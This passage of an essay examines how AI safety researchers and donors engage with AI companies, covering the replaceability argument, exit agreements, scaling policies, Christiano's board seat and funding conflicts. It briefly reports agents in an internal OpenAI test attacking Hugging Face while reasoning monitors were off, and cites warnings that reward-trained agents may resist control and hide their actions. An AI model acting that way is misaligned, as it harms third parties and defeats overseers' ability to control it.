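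Ngo was also a participant. When he resigned from OpenAI, he wrote in a public letter that he had "really enjoyed" working there and that his concerns were only one of his reasons for leaving, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He gave his much harsher account later. After seeing further evidence, he also withdrew one accusation, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with size. His account is more reliable on who worked on which project than on why they did it.

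### What the defenders say

Some of Ngo's readers offered a simpler explanation. Making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, especially while the systems were weak, so a group that sincerely tried to do both would have got further with capabilities. Talking about the importance of AGI was also bound to inspire some listeners to build it. On this view it isn't clear that safety researchers made a mistake, because nobody has shown that they had a better option.

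This explains the outcome without assuming bad faith, but it doesn't justify the plan. Every project in the table advanced both capabilities and safety, and if people knew that capabilities were the easier part, they had good reason to avoid such projects.

Another reply is that, without Anthropic, a less cautious company might now be at the frontier, doing less alignment research and opposing any slowdown. One reader predicted that Anthropic would probably support efforts to pause, and Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026 supports that prediction. But whether Anthropic improved matters depends on when the imagined alternative history begins. By 2021 OpenAI was already scaling up language models, and a cautious rival could plausibly have helped. Ngo starts earlier and points out that Amodei, while at OpenAI, had helped to create the race that Anthropic later entered.

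The companies have also produced safety research that even Ngo values. He praises early work by Chris Olah's team at Anthropic on what happens inside neural networks, and a study of how well language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Other insiders took what they had learned into government, including Irving, who joined Britain's AI Safety Institute. He has written that safety work at companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, but found them uncomfortable to live with from day to day.

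There is no common unit for comparing these benefits with the acceleration. People who think alignment is fairly easy tend to see the extra research as worth the lost time, whereas those who think it needs decades of theoretical work see the lost time as the greater harm.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Most people who join a company they distrust rely at some point on the idea that they are replaceable. A researcher may reason that if she turns down the job, somebody less careful will take it and the project will hardly slow down.

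Suppose a company wants to hire ten researchers. Each of them estimates, correctly, that if she alone stayed out, the project would be delayed by one week. But the ten are most of the people who know how to do the work, and if they all stayed out, the delay would be a year. The delay might grow like this:

| Number who stay out | Total delay | Added by the last to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 1 week |
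| 2 | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 4 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 9 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 13 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 8 | 28 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 10 | 52 weeks | 13 weeks |

Suppose also that each researcher would do safety work inside the company worth as much as a three-week delay. A researcher who expects the other nine to join compares three weeks gained with one week lost, and joins. All ten reason the same way, and each calculates her own effect correctly. Yet together they gain the equivalent of 30 weeks and lose 52, which leaves them 22 weeks worse off than if they had all refused.

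If each person's safety work is worth b weeks, joining looks worthwhile to her whenever b is greater than 1. But it is better for all ten to join than to refuse only if 10b is greater than 52, or b is greater than 5.2. If b is between 1 and 5.2, well-meaning people who each follow the argument from replaceability will do harm as a group.

The argument holds when the replacements come from outside the group. If the company could find an equally skilled stranger within a week of each refusal, ten refusals would delay it by only ten weeks, and the researchers would do better to join. It can also hold for a job that adds little to a company's speed, such as guarding a model against theft.

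The argument that someone else will do it anyway fails when the other party is making the same argument. Ngo thinks this happened with ChatGPT. He doesn't clearly remember how its developers justified releasing it, but expects they thought another company would release a chatbot if they didn't. The people most likely to do so were safety-minded researchers elsewhere, who were telling themselves the same thing about OpenAI.

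Organisations that advise many people are in a different position from any one recruit. An adviser who influences all ten researchers should look at the last row of the table, whatever the merits of each job listing. 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a critic complained that some of them, such as IT support and product engineering, had little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had pointed out and kept most of the rest.

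The ten could also each promise to stay out if at least five others did. Once five people have refused, the sixth adds four weeks by refusing, which is more than the three weeks her safety work is worth. Nobody would have to make a pointless sacrifice, but the ten would have to talk before accepting their jobs and be able to see who kept the promise.

Many people at the companies had another reason not to worry about delay, called the overhang argument. If researchers hold back now, easy improvements pile up until somebody makes them all at once, so progress is slower at first but then more sudden. In the example, if catching up later cancelled half of every delay, ten refusals would save only 26 weeks. The safety work would be worth 30 weeks, so joining would be right again.

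So much depends on whether the catching up is real. Christiano argued that investing in language-model agents early would significantly slow later progress by using up the easy improvements. Sam Altman said something similar about algorithms and computing power. Ngo says he stopped believing Altman's explanation when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would supply the computing power that was supposed to be the limit.

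Ngo's broader objection is that people applied the argument to every input to AI. Those who improved algorithms said that chips would be the bottleneck, while others found reasons to increase investment or bring in more researchers. Because somebody was working on each possible bottleneck, little was left to slow AI progress later. Ngo compares these people to a fund manager who says that the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. Selling in time is possible, but a client should want better evidence than the manager's confidence that he can do it.

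### The price of speaking after leaving

An insider who hopes to influence a company has to be able to tell outsiders when she has failed. OpenAI's exit terms made this very expensive. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, saw the agreement in 2024. It barred former employees from criticising the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

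Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Documents that came out later carried his signature and gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. If a former employee with $2 million in shares thinks one critical remark would create a 5% chance of losing them, the expected cost of that remark is $100,000.

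Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. His willingness to give it up later made his warnings more credible, but very few people will speak out if they must give up most of what they own to do so.

After the reports, OpenAI began contacting former employees to release them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* found that few people had publicly confirmed this, but that is weak evidence that the rest were still bound. Piper later wrote that she was confident the company had released nearly everyone, except some whose agreements bound both sides, and that most had not announced it. The list also raised concern because it named people such as the technology chief of the UK AI Safety Institute and the head of governance at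 Apollo Research, which tests AI models. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that it is hard to trust people to evaluate a company they may have promised not to criticise. Defenders answered that most of these jobs did not involve public criticism, which is fair, but an outsider could not have known to ask whether an agreement had affected somebody's judgment.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published a letter on the "right to warn". *OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the letter as calling for a way for staff to act if a frontier AI company endangers safety. Removing the exit terms would help only people who had left. Current employees also need someone outside the company whom they may legally tell, and protection from being fired for doing so. Such a procedure should settle cases like the dispute over the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October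 2026.

### Promises to stop

Companies offered their safety staff a different kind of assurance by publishing scaling policies. In these policies, they promise to test models for dangerous abilities as the models improve, and to add safeguards or stop if the results reach certain levels. The promises are definite enough that an employee can hold her managers to them and recognize when the company has broken them.

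However, the companies write the policies themselves and can change them. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under part of the new wording, which *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns, Cites Existential Threat* quotes from an Axios report, Anthropic would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

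Axios connected the change to companies racing to be first. A possible reason, suggested by the wording itself, is that a company that stops while its rivals are close behind lets them overtake without making the world safer. This is the replaceability argument again, applied to a company instead of a researcher, and it has the same flaw. At most one developer can have a significant lead. If every developer adopted the clause, none would have to stop in a close race. Armstrong and his colleagues' model suggests that a close race is also when a leader is most tempted to cut precautions.

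The clause still allows Anthropic to be more careful than it has promised, and in late 2026 the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But employees and outsiders can't plan around a decision that depends on how the leadership feels about its competitors.

OpenAI has two safety policies, and the one with legal force is weaker. Its Preparedness Framework says that the company will stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability in certain areas, and it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and OpenAI risks penalties under California's law if it violates it. Not For Private Gain found that the newer document leaves out the promise to stop, mostly covers models released to outsiders, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside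 input, whereas the older one commits it to outside testing.

The older framework also lacked safeguards for models at the critical level, which OpenAI said it would add before any model reached that level. It had not added them when it judged that its Astra model had reached the critical level in cyber operations. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation, and announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Employees could reasonably take some comfort from the pause, but the company was choosing its precautions after the danger had appeared.

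### Christiano returns to OpenAI

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board. The Foundation is the nonprofit that has controlled OpenAI's business, a public-benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, since a restructuring in October 2025. Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

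He kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, but will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from all evaluations makes sense, because a director of OpenAI shouldn't be grading its competitors either. But the government also loses his help with the work he is best known for.

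Christiano explained his decision in a personal statement on the same day. OpenAI has predicted that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months, and he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He writes that in the six months after that point, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to resist human control and hide what they have done. He expects people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without much better alignment.

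He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because a developer can do a lot on its own, such as slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is sensible because his presence there might otherwise reassure them.

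Ngo responded that he was sad and disappointed. He said that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with less integrity. He took Christiano's appointment as a commitment not to speak plainly about AI companies. Ngo also resigned his membership of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, because he believes Christiano has more influence on it than anyone else.

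Some readers defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people could give up speaking in public to advise a company from within, while others could stay independent and speak freely. A skeptic found it strange that everyone accepted having to choose. He said he often wondered what Christiano would think about a new development and no longer knew whose writing to look up. Christiano's reputation came partly from years of arguing in public, and each additional role he takes makes it harder for him to keep doing that.

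One critic thinks it is unethical to do technical work for OpenAI, but he thought a seat on the safety committee was defensible because it involves oversight rather than building. He trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the committee proved useless. The news of Christiano's old exit agreement made him hesitate, although he found Christiano's explanation reasonable.

### What the safety committee can do

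Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but notes that nobody has said which models the committee delayed or why.

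Power over releases does little to address dangers that arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test at OpenAI. Staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that it did not have to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

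It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members work part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Such a committee depends on managers to tell it what to worry about. Christiano's technical knowledge should help him ask better questions, but he will also need people who can check the answers.

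Christiano's appointment does seem to address another weakness. Until then, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, and so oversaw decisions they had helped make. The restructuring agreements required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who sat only on its own board, and Christiano appears to be that director.

### Resigning, refusing or staying

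In the same week, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Employees' shares begin to vest after six months, and he had worked there for four, so he left with none, as he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning covered both companies.

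Coxon's announcement reached more than 100 million people. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, it differed from earlier resignations because important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some workers at the leading companies asked executives for a pause, and that Altman told OpenAI's staff he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. Coxon was a junior employee, but his short message helped get more senior people to say openly what they had been saying in private. The Hugging Face attack also contributed,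 because it had already alarmed people.

Weeks earlier, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, had left in February with a public letter. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason, saying only how hard it was to let values govern actions. Ngo's complaint was therefore roughly right when he made it, though Coxon soon made it outdated.

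People who defend staying say that resignations remove the most careful employees and leave the decisions to everyone else. Some recommend that employees refuse harmful work instead of resigning, and let the company decide whether to fire them. Firing a respected researcher for a moral objection would embarrass her managers and worry her colleagues, so the managers might negotiate. One OpenAI researcher says he joined with a commitment not to do harmful work, including work on capabilities, though he had an unusually relaxed manager and an established reputation.

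Research on other institutions gives this idea some support. Pinckney and Trilling (2024) studied campaigns against elected governments that were eroding democracy. The campaigns succeeded 67% of the time when people inside important institutions refused to cooperate, compared with 33% when those people protested verbally. The cases are few and the figures show only a correlation. A company can also replace an employee much more easily than a government can replace its judges.

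In practice, a company can avoid openly firing a troublesome researcher for dissent by giving her a harmless project and dismissing her later for an unrelated mistake. Most safety jobs also don't include a clearly unethical task that she could refuse in front of witnesses. Outsiders can confirm that someone has resigned, but they can rarely tell whether a person who stayed is resisting or has just grown used to the place.

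Staying makes most sense for someone with a specific power she would lose by leaving, such as a vote on releases, and less for someone whose main influence is that colleagues like her. Either of them should ask a friend outside the company to tell her if her reasons for staying keep changing.

### Conditions for working with a company

These disputes suggest three conditions for cooperation with an AI company to do more than improve its reputation. An insider should be free to criticise the company in public. She should have enough authority to change a decision, and the information and staff to use that authority. She should also say in advance what would make her leave, which is close to Ngo's proposal that people publish the beliefs their choices depend on.

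| Case | Freedom to criticise | Real authority | Public exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at OpenAI, 2017 to 2021 | Poor: little public criticism, and restrictive terms for people who left | Weak: OpenAI scaled up despite internal objections | None from the leading researchers; the company's charter had one |
| Anthropic and its scaling policy | Fairly good in 2026: senior staff publicly said it had no adequate plan | Strong for its leaders, unclear for its safety staff | Yes, but the 2026 revision weakened it |
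| Christiano on the Foundation's board | Partial: he criticised the industry, including OpenAI, but softened his tone as a director | Partial: his committee can halt releases, but its power over training and internal use is unclear | None in his statement |

None of these cases met all three conditions. Freedom to criticise improved the most, largely because journalists exposed OpenAI's exit terms and Kokotajlo had refused to accept them. The October firings suggest that the improvement may not last.

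The easiest gap to close in Christiano's statement is the lack of an exit condition, which would take almost no effort to write. He could say, for example, that he will resign and explain why if OpenAI releases a model against the committee's decision, or hides a serious incident from it for more than a week. A director owes his organisation confidentiality, so he can't promise to reveal everything, but he can promise to leave. If he had announced the condition beforehand, outsiders would know from his resignation what had happened, even if he said nothing more.

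## Taking and giving money, 2017 to 2026

A donor can try to change an AI company by giving it money. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

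### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed general support instead, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the foundation wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would pay for.

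Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. The foundation hoped that close ties to a leading company would help it learn about the field, improve career options for safety researchers and make their concerns more respectable. It also made a forecast that has held up well: if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks.

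Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was frank but did not remove the conflict of interest. The Amodeis now run Anthropic, Karnofsky works there, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy's grant was valuable to OpenAI mainly as an endorsement. By his count, it was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. The foundation wanted to make safety research more respectable, but its support could also reassure people considering working for OpenAI.

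Campos and Schiff report that Moskovitz defended the grant by arguing that OpenAI would not have failed without it. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the defence that OpenAI would otherwise probably have raised money from investors and created its for-profit arm a little before 2019, so the grant slightly delayed that change.

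A critic in the same discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one such model from 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 300, the extra 30 would raise that chance only from 95% to 96%. The reply was that OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, and that investors will fund a research company that has a good story and a few small milestones.

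But if OpenAI barely needed the money, Karnofsky had little leverage. By the defender's own account, Altman would have loved to have the foundation on board but didn't mind if it declined. A director who joins on those terms can do little more than try to persuade his colleagues. The defender says Karnofsky urged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admits that a director's influence is hard to establish.

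Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes ten years of successful grants without mentioning this one. In 2026 a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by the foundation's staff, called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong. That would help because outsiders don't know what Karnofsky asked for or how often he got it.

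### How money can bend advocacy

Donors can change what advocates say without giving them orders. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He compares the foundation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He judges whether funding is too concentrated by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one withdrew. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs a small fund, so he would gain if they spread their money around, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

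People who hope for a grant next year have the same reason to be tactful about a funder as those who have one now. Outsiders cannot easily tell when tact is keeping a group quiet, since a group that doesn't criticize a funder may simply agree with it.

A funder can also change a field by choosing whom to pay. If it supports groups that test models and turns down groups that organise protests, the number of testing groups will grow even though nobody has changed their mind. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Her accusation is hard to test, because a funder that thought protests were a poor strategy would also refuse her.

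Coefficient Giving acknowledges that some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. It adds that right-of-centre groups benefit from donors who are visibly right of centre. Without such donors, Republican lawmakers will hear about AI risk mostly from people they expect to disagree with.

The conflict is strongest when a donor's wealth depends on an AI company. Suppose she owns shares worth $1 billion and has promised 80% of them to charity. Congress is considering a law that would require outside tests before release and cut the company's value by 5%. She would lose $50 million, $10 million of it meant for herself and $40 million for charity. She could oppose the law without feeling selfish, since $40 million would pay 200 safety researchers $200,000 each for a year.

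Suppose she believes that $1 billion of grants would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The lost $40 million would then have lowered it by 0.004 points. If the law would lower it by 0.05 points, it would do more than twelve times as much as the lost grants, and she should support it. But nobody can measure the law's effect. If she gradually persuades herself that the figure is below 0.004, opposing the law will look like the altruistic choice. Her colleagues may own the same shares, and the experts she consults may be hoping for her grants, so she can't rely on them to correct her.

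### Bankman-Fried's gifts

In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to offer the AI safety movement a way to end its dependence on Open Philanthropy. He had made billions of dollars from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and said he would give nearly all of it away. By September 2022 his foundation's Future Fund had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, were also early investors in Anthropic (Dagens PS, *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*), paying about $500 million for their shares.

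Bankman-Fried also financed a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and wanted Congress to do more to prevent pandemics. Flynn lost his Democratic primary in Oregon. Bankman-Fried openly gave about $40 million for the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, while colleagues gave to both parties in their own names. Prosecutors later said that he had used customers' money for more than $100 million of political donations.

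FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that Alameda had spent much of the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some groups also faced demands to return money they had received. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover certain gifts it made, typically in the two years before it failed, so that creditors can share them. A charity can't easily keep such a gift by showing that it acted in good faith, because it gave nothing of equal value in return. If the managers claimed the whole gift, a group that had spent part of it would have to find that money elsewhere. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay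 about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

Bankman-Fried's donations had encouraged people to trust him, although he was giving away other people's money and so sacrificing nothing. His donations showed which causes he wanted to support, or to be seen supporting, but not whether he was honest. A small research group could hardly have audited an exchange that professional investors had misjudged. But it could have asked who else had checked the accounts, whether anyone might reclaim the money, and whether the group would survive if the money stopped. Politicians who took his donations could have asked the same questions.

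The head of the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit funded by the same circle of donors as AI safety groups, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). AI safety groups have so far had little chance to put this into practice.

### Who pays for AI safety now

The table uses rough estimates from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the field's funders. Some money may be counted twice because funders sometimes pass money to each other.

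| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of this money in 2025. Its share will probably fall to a little over half in 2026, but much of the money from new funders comes from a foundation whose wealth is in OpenAI shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also tied to the industry, since its donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

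More donors won't make grants much more varied if they all take the same advice. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. That makes the organisation less dependent on her and Moskovitz, but a small number of its staff still recommend the grants. Coefficient Giving expected each new member of its AI grantmaking team to direct more than $30 million in the first year, so one person's blind spot can affect many organisations.

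The funders can reply, with good reason, that little of the field would exist without them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and granted it $36 million in November 2025. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, says in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He argues that governments move more slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also thinks donors should support causes that have a good ethical argument but no customers or majority of voters behind them.

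Much of the record supports him. The foundation helped pay for widely used tests of models' abilities in biology and hacking, courses that have trained more than 4,500 people, and fellows in congressional offices. In 2015 few other donors would have paid for any of this, because most people thought worrying about AI was strange. But a donor that funded a field early doesn't have to remain dominant once the field has grown, and Coefficient Giving itself asks others to correct its blind spots.

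### Anthropic's new fortunes

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge KSL values at $112 billion. Transformer had estimated it at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The share price fell below the offer price within days, so KSL's figure is already out of date. The founders can also change their minds, and many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring.

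Employees have pledged shares as well, and Anthropic will match them three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It has also set aside 5% of its shares for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch valued the fund at about $80 billion, the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion.

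A law that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would remove nearly $8 billion from that total, almost eight times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year. A rise in Anthropic's value has an even larger effect on the fund, because the fund's stake grows by another 2% of the company at certain valuations. If the share price rose to the first threshold, 50% above the offer price, the fund's holding would more than double in value. People who expect to benefit from the fund therefore have an interest in Anthropic's growth, even if they care little about their own wealth.

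Much of the employees' money will probably go to effective altruist and AI safety groups. Transformer expects groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, such as those that test its models, to do well, and thinks PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the latest revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

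Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, notes that these donations, unlike FTX's, should be safe from clawback because the employees earned their shares honestly. But grantees would still be exposed to a fall in the share price. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for examining AI companies could shrink just when they most need examining. A company short of money has more reason to cut its safety work.

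Anthropic says its fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The rule doesn't cover the company's other money, some of which it gave to the political group Public First Action. A company can also win goodwill with a charitable gift that doesn't mention politics. Anthropic is spending $150 million to place AI coaches in nonprofits. The headline of Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse".

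### OpenAI's foundation as a donor

The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI's business after the 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Most of this wealth is on paper. The foundation's first community grants totaled $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the stake's value. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called them "embarrassingly small" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

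The foundation has since promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year on curing diseases, helping people through economic change, AI resilience and other programmes (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). In October 2026 it gave another $50 million to 163 local nonprofits, which may use any company's AI tools or none (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). This choice matters because a grant that required ChatGPT would be partly an advertisement.

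Its AI resilience programme presents a harder problem. The programme aims to support independent testing of AI models, and its head, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI. If a tester's findings led regulators to delay an important model and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the foundation would lose about $6.5 billion. The foundation's managers may well pay for such work anyway, but a tester who depends on their next grant will know that her report could lose the foundation money.

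OpenAI also pays for policy research directly. Its grantees include the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. Supporting both sides makes the programme less partisan, but when a senator consults experts from both parties about AI and jobs, OpenAI may be funding both sets of experts.

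### What independence costs

Organisations already use several remedies for these conflicts.

| Remedy | Who uses it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Open Philanthropy in 2017; Transformer, which names its funders in its articles | Cheap, but the conflict remains |
| Recusal | Christiano, in his US government post | The organisation loses an expert where he knows most |
| Holding no shares | The trustees who act as a check on Anthropic's management | They give up any share of the company's growth |
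| Several funders | Coefficient Giving grantees that want only a minority of their money from one source | More fundraising, and more chances for a bad project to find a backer |
| Refusing company money | METR; the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | A smaller budget, and more reliance on the remaining donors |
| Letting an outsider choose the grantees | OpenAI, through the UK AI Security Institute | The company gives up control, but can decline to pay again |

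Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, which is a partial form of divestment. For the imaginary donor, the same step would remove the smaller part of her conflict, the $10 million she would have kept. The other $40 million would still be a conflict, because the money available for charity would still depend on Anthropic's share price.

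Selling the shares would remove that conflict too, but it can be very expensive. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and missed nearly all of Anthropic's later growth. A foundation that had done the same would have far less to give away now. As a compromise, a foundation could sell gradually on a schedule fixed in advance, so that nobody has to decide just before a vote in Congress whether to sell.

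METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from those companies' staff. But strict rules can make an organisation more dependent on its remaining funders. Transformer's journalists are freer to criticise Anthropic than they would be if Anthropic funded them, but they have an obvious reason to be careful about Coefficient Giving, their main funder.

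Contracts can protect researchers who take company money. OpenAI is giving $2 million for research on AI and children under terms that let the scientists control their conclusions and publish negative results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). It also gave $7.5 million for alignment research through the UK AI Security Institute, which oversees the programme using its existing process for choosing grants (Business Today, 2026). Such terms can't guarantee funding for later studies, so a large payment in advance gives researchers more independence than a small one that needs annual renewal.

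Having more funders brings back the unilateralist's curse, as Lewars acknowledges. Under the assumptions used earlier for five people with independent errors, a single funder would back a harmful project 16% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 58% of the time. Lewars answers that a handful of professional funders can consult each other. They could also agree that any project with a serious chance of doing harm needs two backers. The chance that a harmful project gets money would then fall to 18%. A good project would miss out only 0.3% of the time, compared with 16% when one funder decides. The rule would work less well if the five had all hired similar people, who would tend to make the same mistakes.

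How much financial independence a group needs depends on its work. A charity that hands out bed nets can accept an Anthropic employee's shares without anyone doubting its judgement about malaria. But a group that helps decide whether Anthropic may release a model should refuse such shares, and donors who want that model tested properly should replace the lost funding.

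## What to tell lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the AI safety movement began to argue openly about whether advocates who word their views carefully for lawmakers are lying. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (who signed as "Gabe"), both from the AI company Conjecture, started the argument with a post called "Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy". Alfour later designed ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers.

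Leahy and Gabe described a way of thinking they kept meeting among researchers, investors and policy staff. Someone believes it would be best if progress towards AGI stopped but thinks this won't happen, so she argues for a milder policy and keeps her real view to herself so that people keep taking her seriously. Although she is careful never to state a falsehood, Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably leaves listeners with false beliefs. They also called it lying for personal gain, since the speaker keeps her influence.

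### The quarrel over a word

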